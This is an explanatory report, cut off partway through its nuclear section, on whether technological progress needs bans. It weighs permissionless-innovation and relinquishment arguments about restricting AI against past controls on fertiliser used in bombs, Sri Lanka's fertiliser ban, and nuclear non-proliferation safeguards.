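# Whether technological progress needs bans on dangerous technologies, and what past bans show about restricting AI

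## The question, and what counts as a successful ban

A technology ban is a legal prohibition on making, holding, selling or using a technology, with or without exceptions. Governments have banned technologies as different as chemical and biological weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and, in many countries, human cloning. People disagree about what these bans show. Some think that progress depends on leaving inventors free, and that bans are harmful and usually mistaken. Others think that progress has always gone together with bans on a few dangerous things, and that artificial intelligence (AI) can be banned too.

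In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman responded a week later in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. Thierer had been arguing against such controls in general for years.

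### Two positions

In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer uses "permissionless innovation" to mean that people may experiment with new technologies and business models unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Society deals with other problems as they turn up. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the invention, whereas the precautionary principle requires the inventor to show first that it will cause no harm. Thierer wants policy to follow evidence of concrete harm rather than worst-case hypotheticals, and he thinks remedies after the event are almost always better than controls in advance. He notes that hardly anyone who uses the phrase "permissionless innovation" wants to abolish existing laws or agencies.

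The best argument for this default is that regulators who demand proof of safety at the outset block the trial and error that makes a technology safe. Early planes, trains and cars were dangerous, and Thierer argues in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* that strict precaution would have banned all of them before engineers learned from failures how to make them safe. In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, he predicts that wherever precaution prevails, people will get fewer services, higher prices and slower growth.

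In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) makes a more sweeping version of the growth argument. He says growth comes from population, natural resources and technology, and that only technology can sustain it because population is levelling off or shrinking and resources are limited. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture about 2% of the value they create, while the other 98% goes to everyone else. If that is right, a ban mainly hurts people who never learn what they missed. Andreessen concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". But Nordhaus's estimate covers only benefits. A technology can also harm people who had no part in building it, and Andreessen says little about how to weigh those harms.

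On the other side, the classic statement is Bill Joy's essay in Wired (2000). Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread without limit. These technologies might also require little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large installations. He thought defences would be about as dangerous as the threats, so the only option he saw was "relinquishment", which meant not developing technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the US decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. Such weapons take great effort to create but are easy to copy afterwards, so a country that develops them ends up helping its enemies get them.

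Critics replied within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy's proposed relinquishment unrealistic and said he had ignored earlier work on the same dangers. His forecasts have a mixed record. He thought it quite likely that "assemblers", machines that build almost anything molecule by molecule, would become possible within 20 years, and nobody has built one. A ban in 2000 on everything that alarmed him would have covered a good deal of useful research to prevent at least one danger that had not appeared by the time he expected.

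Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a much narrower ban. They want governments everywhere to stop research towards AI that is smarter than people, because they expect such a system, built with anything like present methods, to kill everyone. Yet on most other technologies they sound like Thierer. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, they write that humanity regulates technology "far too much, in many cases". They believe the US Food and Drug Administration kills more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by stopping bad ones, that zoning laws have made housing too expensive, and that regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. They also find it absurd that every US state makes hair stylists pass a licensing exam.

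### How much the two sides share

Andreessen, too, counts the blocking of civilian nuclear power among the worst mistakes of his lifetime. Thierer and Wilt attack occupational licensing in a checklist for policymakers, also titled *Permissionless Innovation*. Advocates and opponents of a ban hold very similar views on drugs, housing, energy and the licensing of trades such as hairdressing.

Thierer's rule has an exception. Point nine of the checklist accepts targeted laws where there is potential for "clear, catastrophic, immediate, and irreversible harm", and mentions human cloning and genetic experiments as subjects that might call for them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI falls under this exception. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that the bar for state intervention should not be low, but argue that superintelligence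 clears any reasonable bar.

People still disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and how much proof should be needed before acting. Trial and error works when people survive to learn from the error, as engineers do after a plane crash. If an invention killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it, so a rule that required evidence of concrete harm would take effect too late. But people can imagine a worst case for almost any powerful technology, and a government that acted on all of them would have stopped the development of planes. Neither waiting for evidence of harm nor acting on every worst case settles what to do about a technology whose danger is disputed but would be irreversible if real.

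### Three claims that people run together

Supporters of bans may claim that bans are feasible, meaning that governments can agree on them and most people will obey. They may also claim that the benefits of bans outweigh the drawbacks or, most boldly, that progress needs bans. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology law, asks whether restraint over AI would be desirable and, separately, whether it would be viable. The two answers can easily differ. A 2026 Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, concludes that AI is definitely dangerous, that governments should certainly try to regulate it, and that the attempt will probably fail. Yudkowsky and Soares treat hairdressing licences as the reverse case, perfectly feasible but not worth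 having.

Thierer objects to an AI ban partly because he doubts it is feasible. His study for the R Street Institute, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls bans and pauses largely futile because no major power will restrict itself while its rivals continue. It also grants that treaties can help against some malicious uses, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons. Past cases can test this objection fairly directly, since they show whether rivals agreed to bans and complied with them.

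It is much harder to establish that progress *needs* bans. The weak version of this claim is only that progress and bans have coexisted, which is true but proves little. Chemistry kept advancing after states outlawed chemical weapons, but it might have advanced just as well if they had not. The strong version is that without certain bans progress would have stopped or reversed, for instance because a catastrophe destroyed the society making it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the strong version only for AI. For everything else they recommend going faster, with more reactors and more biochemistry, so long as it is "the sort of mad science that leaves behind survivors". Economists have tried to model this trade-off between growth and the risk of ruin, but a historical case can show at most that a particular ban averted a particular harm.

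### From purchase records to prohibition

"Ban" is often a loose word for any restriction. The milder measures are far more common:

- Purchase records oblige a seller to note who bought a dangerous product and how much. The sale still goes ahead.
- Licensing allows an activity only to approved persons or sites.
- An export control forbids or licenses the sale of goods, software or knowledge abroad, and may leave domestic use alone.
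- A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary. A law can impose one, and so can a funder or an agreement among practitioners.
- A ban prohibits the technology itself, sometimes with exceptions for research or medicine.

Governments mostly license or keep records of fertiliser, pathogen research and nuclear materials rather than banning them. In the United States, a private company may enrich uranium (concentrate the form that sustains a chain reaction) only under government oversight. These cases are therefore precedents for milder restrictions on AI, though some people cite them as precedents for banning it.

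The order of the list is only a rough guide to severity. A licence that nobody can obtain is a ban in practice, which is roughly what Andreessen, Yudkowsky and Soares all allege about American nuclear power. A moratorium that nobody lifts is also a ban in practice.

Governments often choose the milder forms because the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is a fertilizer that can also be made into explosives. Dual use also complicates verification, the inspections, records and measurements that others use to check compliance. Joy argued in his Wired essay that verification gets harder in proportion to the difficulty of telling the forbidden activity from the permitted one. He thought the nuclear case was comparatively easy because civil and military work could be separated reasonably well and other countries could measure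 the radioactivity from bomb tests.

Restrictions on a technology are easier to enforce when there is a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or small group of suppliers that everyone who wants the technology depends on. Yudkowsky and Soares see one in AI today, since the most advanced systems require huge numbers of specialised chips and enormous amounts of electricity. The plan in *The Closing Window* (2026) relies on this chokepoint by having inspectors track chip production closely, so that new chips go only to monitored data centres. But a chokepoint can disappear. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development if chips and methods keep improving. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would therefore restrict research into better AI chips and into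 ways of training AI outside monitored sites.

### Four tests

Whether a restriction succeeded depends on the measure used, so this report applies four to every case: compliance, burden on legitimate use, duration and harm averted.

Compliance is the share of people, firms or states that keep the rule. A restriction can succeed despite some violations, and *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the conventions on chemical and biological weapons matter even when states violate them. How much compliance is enough depends on the danger. Each homemade bomb that a ban prevents is a gain, even if people build others. But Andrea Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that if any country develops superintelligence, every nation is under threat. If that is right, a ban on superintelligence with 95% compliance has failed.

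Cost to legitimate use covers the money, delays and lost opportunities that a ban imposes on lawful users. Enforcement is an additional burden. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says nuclear non-proliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and continuing investment. The largest loss from a ban may be hard to see because it consists of products that arrive late or never arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares count such missing or delayed medicines when they say that drug regulation kills more people than it saves, but they give no figure for them.

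Duration is how long the restriction held, compared with how long it needed to. A one-year moratorium that lasted the full year and gave researchers time to write safety rules served its purpose. Survival alone is weak evidence of success, since useless rules can last for generations. Thierer and Wilt propose that legislators periodically review old rules and, within 18 months to two years, repeal any that no longer have a compelling reason behind them.

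The most important test of a ban is how much harm it averted, and this test is also the hardest to apply. Averted harm is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without the restriction, which nobody can observe. Researchers can compare the years before and after a rule, or places with and without it. But governments tend to act when a danger is at its peak, or when a technology is already losing its appeal, and in either case the harm might have fallen anyway. It is also hard to establish why people didn't build a technology. Maas points out that technologies nobody built leave few traces, and that observers later assume they would never have worked. He also mentions mechanised sawmills in England, which went undeveloped for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

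It is harder to tell whether a ban worked when the disaster it is meant to prevent is rare. Suppose a catastrophe would have a 1% chance of happening each year without a ban. The chance of 50 years without the catastrophe would then be 0.99^50, or about 60%, so there would probably be no disaster in that time even if a ban did nothing.

Even for frequent harms, a high compliance rate can be misleading because of displacement, which is a shift to another material, method or country in response to a restriction. In an invented example, a thousand workshops clean metal with solvent A, which poisons an average of 0.5 workers per workshop each year, or 500 in total. The government bans it and 950 workshops obey. Of these, 150 switch to a water-based cleaner that harms nobody. This is a true substitute, meaning a safer product that does the same legitimate job. The other 800 switch to solvent B,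 which the law does not mention and which poisons 0.55 workers per workshop each year.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops using solvent A | 1,000 | 50 |
| Workshops using solvent B | 0 | 800 |
| Workshops using the water-based cleaner | 0 | 150 |
| Workers poisoned by A | 500 | 25 |
| Workers poisoned by B | 0 | 440 |
| All workers poisoned | 500 | 465 |

An inspector who counts only solvent A will report 95% compliance and a 95% fall in poisonings. Poisonings from both solvents together fell by only 35 cases, or 7%, because the ban removed 475 cases (950 × 0.5) and the switch to solvent B added 440 (800 × 0.55). If 864 workshops had switched instead of 800, the ban would have done slightly more harm than good with the same compliance. If each complying workshop spent $2,000 on new equipment, the total cost was $1.9 million, or $4,000 per solvent A case eliminated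 but about $54,000 per case prevented overall.

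## Fertiliser that can be made into explosives

Farmers in many countries depend on ammonium nitrate to supply their crops with nitrogen. Terrorists and insurgents have also used it in homemade bombs for decades. It is hard to restrict because farmers buy it in bulk every season from many dealers, while a bomber needs comparatively little and only has to find one willing seller.

The war in Afghanistan shows how little of the fertiliser supply bombers need. Insurgents there carried out about 14,500 bomb attacks in 2012, many or most of them with bombs made from fertiliser. Based on figures in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops*, the amount the bombers used that year, plus the amount coalition forces seized, came to about 0.06% of Pakistan's annual output of that type of fertiliser. Even if a rule had kept 99% of that output in farmers'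 hands, the remaining 1% would have been more than fifteen times the amount used and seized.

Most governments have therefore restricted only the strongest grades or limited who may buy.

### The 79% limit in Ireland

In 1972, early in the conflict over Northern Ireland, the authorities on both sides of the Irish border restricted fertiliser containing more than 79% ammonium nitrate by weight. Sir John Wheeler, a Northern Ireland minister, told the UK Parliament in the mid-1990s that the northern rule prohibited such fertiliser unless the Secretary of State had issued a licence. In 2004, a minister in the Republic of Ireland told the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that the Republic's 1972 order classed ammonium nitrate and any fertiliser above the limit as explosives, so the existing controls on importing, storing and licensing explosives applied to them.

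Farmers in Northern Ireland still had a close substitute. Most fertiliser there is based on calcium ammonium nitrate, which the law permits, according to ProtectUK's *Securing fertiliser in Northern Ireland* (2022), a page of security advice from the British police. The same page gives the 79% limit as current law, so the rule had lasted fifty years by then. The Republic's order was in force in 2004, when officials were considering controls on certain imported blends as well. The Republic now also applies the European Union's rules on bomb ingredients.

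The rule had much less effect on the bombs. More than twenty years after it came in, Wheeler told Parliament that fertiliser based on ammonium nitrate had been the "principal and most common ingredient" in terrorist bombs in Northern Ireland. The US National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) later concluded that the controls had been too narrow, dealing with one chemical at a time, and that the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group, had changed its tactics and kept causing as much damage. The limit may still have taken up the IRA's time and effort, or led to failed bombs, but a count of the damage would not show that.

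### Bans in Afghanistan and Pakistan

Afghanistan went further and banned the fertiliser altogether. The Christian Science Monitor dates the Afghan ban on calcium ammonium nitrate to 2009, and reports that Pakistan banned several ammonium nitrate fertilisers in large parts of the border region the same year. *Fertiliser Ban Hits Afghan Farmers* (Safi, 2011) dates President Hamid Karzai's order against importing and selling ammonium nitrate to 2010. Calcium ammonium nitrate, the main problem fertiliser in Afghanistan, was an acceptable replacement in Northern Ireland, where most farmers use it legally.

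In theory, the region's fertiliser supply should have been fairly easy to control, because Afghanistan made almost none of its own and one company, the Fatima Group of Lahore, supplied most of what people used in the area. The US government also had leverage over the company. In 2011 Congress threatened to withhold $700 million in aid to Pakistan, and the company agreed to put its fertiliser in distinctively coloured bags so customs officers could spot it. Later it stopped distributing in the two provinces that border Afghanistan and took back stock from 228 dealers. Pentagon officials also wanted the company to dye the fertiliser itself, which smugglers could otherwise pass off as soap powder.

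But controlling the factory did not stop middlemen from buying fertiliser in Pakistan and smuggling it into Afghanistan, where they supplied ordinary farmers as well as insurgents. A smuggler with thousands of farmers to sell to could stay in business without selling to bombers. There were 56% more bomb attacks in 2012 than in 2009. The war intensified over those years, so the rise does not prove that the bans had no effect, but nothing in the attack figures suggests that they worked.

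The bans hurt farmers in any case. Before 2009 calcium ammonium nitrate was cheaper than urea, the main alternative, an official of the Afghan agriculture department told The Christian Science Monitor. Afterwards it disappeared from the cities and became too expensive. Urea was a poor replacement, because much of the border region has no irrigation and urea works badly in rain-fed fields. A researcher at Pakistan's National Fertilizer Development Centre said the Pakistani ban had devastated farmers in the tribal areas. An American agricultural expert warned that higher fertiliser prices gave Afghan wheat and cotton farmers another reason to switch to opium, because farmers usually buy fertiliser on credit against their harvest and opium growers could get such credit easily.

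Safi interviewed farmers in Kapisa, a province in eastern Afghanistan. One said his wheat harvest had fallen from 11 tons to four. A merchant who used to send about three tons of prunes a year to India had managed just over one. The head of the provincial agriculture department disagreed. He saw no effect on harvests and suggested that pests were to blame. A lecturer at an agricultural institute in the next province thought the symptoms farmers described pointed to a lack of nitrogen, which supports the farmers. Still, these are a few people's recollections of one bad year, and nobody compared their fields with similar fields that still received the fertiliser.

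It is unclear whether the Afghan ban remained in force after the government that issued it fell to the Taliban in 2021, or whether Pakistan still enforces its restrictions along the border.

### Who may buy in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) restricts explosives precursors, which are chemicals that people can turn into explosives. Since February 2021, members of the general public may not acquire, possess or use certain precursors, including ammonium nitrate, above set concentrations. Other buyers are subject to checks.

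For some of these chemicals, a member state may license private buyers instead. Before granting a licence, officials must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker concentration or a different substance would do, and how the applicant will store it. They must also check for criminal convictions anywhere in the Union. A licence lasts at most three years. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 17 countries with a prohibition and eight with some form of licensing. The 17 include Norway, which is outside the Union but applies the regulation.

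Businesses, including farms, may still buy. The seller must ask for proof of identity, company details and the intended use, and must judge whether that use fits the customer's trade. One check covers a customer's similar purchases for a year. The seller keeps the records for 18 months, because a bomber may act long after buying. The seller must report a purchase within 24 hours if it looks suspicious, for example because the customer cannot explain what the chemical is for or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The seller may refuse the sale but does not have to. Online marketplaces have the same duty to report.

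These rules replaced a weaker 2013 regulation. In the preamble to the new rules, the European Union said the old ones had helped reduce the threat but had not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring the chemicals. Terrorists used various homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019.

The European Commission is now reviewing the 2019 regulation. It called for evidence in July 2024, according to *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)* by Europalov, a Norwegian tracker of EU law, and held a public consultation from March to June 2025. The regulation required an evaluation by 2 February 2026. In its counter-terrorism agenda of that month, the Commission described the review as still under way. It had promised in *ProtectEU* (2025), its internal security strategy, to propose a revised law during 2026. The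 2019 rules stay in force until the Union adopts a revised law.

The gap for farms is the hardest to close. On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a fertiliser car bomb outside government offices in Oslo. He had registered a farming business and rented a farm, so his order looked to a supplier like any other farmer's.

The current regulation would not necessarily have stopped Breivik. Its definition of a professional user includes part-time farmers, whatever the size of their land. He would have had to show identification, give details of his business and state what the fertiliser was for, all of which he could have done. Stopping him would have depended on the seller noticing something wrong, such as an order too large for legitimate use, and reporting it, and on the police acting in time. A government could demand more, such as a background check on every farmer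 who buys fertiliser, but the Union has millions of farms, and very few farmers plan to build a bomb.

### Two American programmes

The United States planned to vet farmers anyway. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. In 2011 the department proposed a rule requiring buyers and sellers to register with the government, which would screen them against its terrorist watch list, but it never put the rule into force.

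A second programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), required plants and warehouses that held more than a threshold amount of certain chemicals to assess their vulnerabilities and meet security standards. Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023 and had not renewed it two years later. Other federal rules on chemicals mostly cover import, manufacture and bulk transport, and some states and trade associations have their own schemes.

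The National Academies noted that, by 2018, the United States had not had a major domestic vehicle bomb attack since the 1990s. If the purchase rule had taken effect in 2011, its supporters could have credited it with the lack of such attacks afterwards.

### One chemical or many

The National Academies committee thought the proposed American rule would have been too narrow even if the government had carried it out. Attackers can choose among many chemicals, and the IRA had shown that they will switch. So the committee recommended controls that cover several chemicals at once. It ranked 28 chemicals in three groups by how versatile each one is, whether bombers have used it before and whether it depends on other ingredients. It warned that the ranking isn't fixed and that a chemical from the lowest group could become a priority at any time.

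The committee's other main concern was retail. Federal agencies monitored factories and bulk shipments, but hardly anyone monitored sales in shops and online, where a lone attacker is likely to buy. Manufacturers could name the distributors they dealt with directly, but many trade representatives admitted that they did not know how the chemicals reached online retailers. Online sellers also never meet their customers, so they miss some suspicious behaviour that shows only face to face.

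For sales to private buyers the committee set out four options:

- ban the sale of certain chemicals above a given amount or strength;
- require a licence, possibly with a background check;
- keep a register of purchases, with proof of identity and a signature;
- add training, outreach and reporting to the existing rules, without any new restriction.

It did not choose among the four. It said any of them might or might not be worth the cost, and recommended a more detailed analysis before the government decided.

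The committee's evidence on the effects of controls came mainly from Europe, where governments had tried bans, licences and registers under the 2013 regulation. Preliminary evidence suggested that these controls had reduced the amount of precursor chemicals on the market and helped the authorities investigate suspicious incidents. They had also had some adverse effects on industry and users, which the committee did not quantify in its conclusions.

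This evidence is compatible with what happened in Northern Ireland. The IRA was a large organisation with experienced bomb-makers and years to work around a restriction on one material. Someone acting alone has fewer alternatives and has to approach a seller who may call the police. Controls on many chemicals, with a duty to report, should therefore work better against amateurs than the 79% limit did against the IRA. But a smaller supply and better investigations don't show how many attacks were prevented, and nobody has produced a count.

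Even a comprehensive list would leave attackers with options. Most explosives incidents recorded in the United States involve commercial products rather than homemade mixtures, and terrorists in several countries have turned to knives, guns and vehicles. The controls can still save lives, because an attacker with a knife will usually kill fewer people than one with a large bomb.

### Sri Lanka's ban on all chemical fertiliser

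In May 2021 Sri Lanka imposed a far broader ban, on imports of all chemical fertiliser. Its reasons, which included saving foreign currency, were unrelated to explosives. The country imported more than 95% of its fertiliser and had little organic material to replace it. The government reversed the ban in November amid widespread unrest.

This ban is valuable to economists because few bans on a farm input have been so sudden or so complete. *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2026) combines customs records, agricultural statistics, satellite estimates of crop yields and individual firms' export records. Fertiliser imports fell by more than 99% within four months and stayed low afterwards. Farmers did not switch to organic fertiliser, whose share never rose above 4%. Adjusted for weather, rice yields fell by about 25% in the main growing season.

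To separate the ban's effect from that of Sri Lanka's wider economic crisis of 2022, the researchers ranked exporters by how much fertiliser their crops normally need, based on what each firm had exported before the ban. Over the next four quarters, exports by the firms most reliant on fertiliser fell by 35% relative to those of less reliant firms. A general economic collapse would have hurt both groups, so a gap that large is good evidence that the ban itself did much of the damage.

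These comparisons cannot show how much worse off people were overall. To estimate this, Ghose and colleagues modelled the economy with 25 districts and three kinds of people: farmers who own land, workers who can change jobs, and workers tied to the tea estates. They expressed the harm as the cut in income that would have left a person equally badly off if prices had not changed.

| Group | Estimated loss, as a share of income |
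|---|---|
| Average of the whole population | 7.3% |
| Workers who can move between jobs | 0.7% |
| Farmers | about 19.5% |
| Farmers in the districts that rely most on fertiliser | up to 23% |

Mobile workers lost little because they could take jobs in manufacturing, while farmers could not move their land. The model also implies that the ban, which was meant to save foreign currency, cut agricultural export earnings by $596 million.

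The same model is a reason for caution about predictions of ruin. Most evidence on what fertiliser does for crops comes from trials with small groups of farmers, which do not change wages or food prices. A national shortage lowers wages, because farms need fewer workers, and raises crop prices, because food becomes scarce. These changes made the drop in rice production 39% smaller than it would otherwise have been, so simply scaling up the field trials would have overstated the damage to harvests.

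Ghose and colleagues also used the model to estimate that Sri Lanka would lose about 0.2% of income if war in the Persian Gulf cut its fertiliser supply by 36%. The near-total ban cut supply by less than three times as much but did roughly 35 times the harm.

Part of that difference comes from the model's harvest equation, a standard form known as Cobb-Douglas, in which output is proportional to the amount of fertiliser raised to some power. If that power were 0.1 (an invented figure) and everything else stayed constant, losing 36% of the fertiliser would leave 0.64^0.1 of the harvest, or about 96%, and losing 99% would leave 0.01^0.1, or about 63%. Each tonne lost reduces the harvest by more than the one before. The exact ratio of 35 depends on the form of the equation, but the general pattern is plausible because a farmer who is somewhat short of fertiliser can spread it more thinly or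 save it for the best fields, which a farmer with none cannot do.

Compliance with Sri Lanka's ban was high, and imports almost ceased, but the ban lasted only six months. Northern Ireland's limit, which banned only the strongest grades and left farmers a fertiliser they could use, was still in force after fifty years.

The harm a ban does depends on more than its breadth, however. Afghanistan banned only one kind of fertiliser, and its agriculture ministry said that two other kinds would replace it. But the farmers in Kapisa said they had asked officials for help several times and received none.

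## Nuclear materials

Far fewer people have a use for the ingredients of a nuclear weapon than for fertiliser. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only a limited number of reactors and laboratories outside the armed forces work with them. Uranium ore is fairly common, but turning it into either material takes large, costly plants with specialised equipment. Satellites can photograph the plants being built, exporters may notice orders for the equipment, and inspectors can find traces of the materials in dust samples.

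Efforts to control the knowledge have gone much worse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and those that deal with secrecy are mostly discouraging. Before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, with limited success at best. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, was far more secretive, but Soviet spies infiltrated it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

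Bombing nuclear plants doesn't remove the knowledge needed to rebuild them either. Israel and the United States struck Iran's plants in June 2025. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said afterwards that a country with enough knowledge and technical ability can rebuild what it has lost, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

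In the first plan for controlling nuclear material, the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international organisation should control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. It also refused the strict monitoring involved (Trager, 2022, *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*). Over the next 18 years, Britain, France and China tested bombs too.

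### The treaty's bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), was more modest. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their arsenals, but they promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others build them. All other members promised never to make or acquire such weapons, and to accept inspections of all their nuclear material.

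In return, every member kept the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology promised to share it. All members also promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. In 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

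The treaty therefore bans the weapons for most members but not for five of them. The dual-use material stays legal everywhere, subject to inspection.

### Keeping account of the material

The IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, work rather like a financial audit. A state first declares the amount and type of its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant. The operators then measure the material that enters and leaves, and the state reports the figures. Inspectors compare the plant's records with those reports, measure the stock and take samples. They also check whether the plant matches its declared design, according to a tutorial by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats.

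Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of material, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If inspectors find only 597 kg, the other 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes or may have been stolen, or the scales may be slightly off. A 1% error in measuring the deliveries alone would be 20 kg. Because these errors grow with the amount of material handled, weighing is less able to show whether a few kilograms are missing from a large plant than from a small one.

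That is one reason inspectors also install seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. According to an introductory leaflet, the IAEA had 23,300 seals and 1,416 cameras in place in 2015.

The agency judges losses of material against a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It aims to detect a loss of that size early enough for other governments to react, and to deter states from diverting material by making early detection likely. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is detection within about a month.

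An audit covers only what the state has declared, and the IAEA's routine inspections are limited to certain points inside declared sites, so a secret plant elsewhere could escape notice. In 1997 the agency's board therefore approved a model for an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol. According to an IAEA overview, a state that accepts it must provide information on everything from its uranium mines to its nuclear waste, and on the sensitive equipment it makes and exports. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with two hours', and can take environmental samples in undeclared places.

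By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements with the IAEA, but only 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. The agency thinks it can credibly rule out hidden activities only in states that have accepted both, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

IAEA safeguards are cheap for a worldwide inspection system. The safeguards department had 883 staff and contractors in 2015 and a budget of €132.5 million, plus €43.3 million in extra contributions. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that Grossi told the UN Security Council that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities in 2025.

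### Lists for exporters

The treaty also forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. The treaty doesn't list the equipment, so a group of exporting countries, the Zangger Committee, drew up a list in 1974.

That same year India, which had never joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common export rules. In 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods, such as machine tools, and began requiring most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Only a few firms can make some of the parts, so export controls can restrict access to them.

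### How many states have the bomb

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Nine states have them today: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Israel has never officially confirmed having them. The nine had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The United States and Russia held about 90% of them.

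Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to stress the danger. His forecast was still far too high, even though many more countries have since acquired the industry and scientists to build a bomb.

States have also abandoned most of the nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, according to Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog, which puts the total at about 31 to 38. If the nine current arsenals came from nine of these programmes, 71% to 76% of them ended without a lasting arsenal. The percentage somewhat overstates restraint, because a government that only considered a bomb and dropped the idea counts as much as one that spent years trying to build one.

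States had various reasons for stopping. The table gives the most commonly cited reasons for some of the better-known cases.

| Country | What it gave up | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Weapons research, wound down in the 1960s | Cost, opposition at home, some confidence in American protection |
| South Korea | A secret programme in the 1970s | American threats to the alliance |
| Taiwan | Secret work in the 1970s and again in the 1980s | American pressure |
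| Argentina and Brazil | Rival programmes with military potential, by the early 1990s | Return of civilian rule, better relations with each other |
| Libya | A secret programme, in 2003 | Sanctions, negotiations, an intercepted shipment |

Argentina and Brazil later inspected each other under a joint system of safeguards they set up in 1991. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, describes this system as an addition to the IAEA's own safeguards.

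South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave all of them up. It had six complete bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. Technicians dismantled them, South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in 1993. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the military case for the bomb had weakened. South Africa also wanted to escape its diplomatic isolation. Some critics suspect that the white government didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a black government.

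No outsider had watched South Africa dismantle its nuclear weapons, so inspectors had to use old production records to work out how much highly enriched uranium the country had made, and then check that the amount it declared was plausible. They could do this because the government cooperated, which is rare among states that have run secret programmes.

### Four failures

**Iraq** joined the treaty in 1969 and let inspectors visit its declared material while secretly running a large enrichment programme. The inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to this failure.

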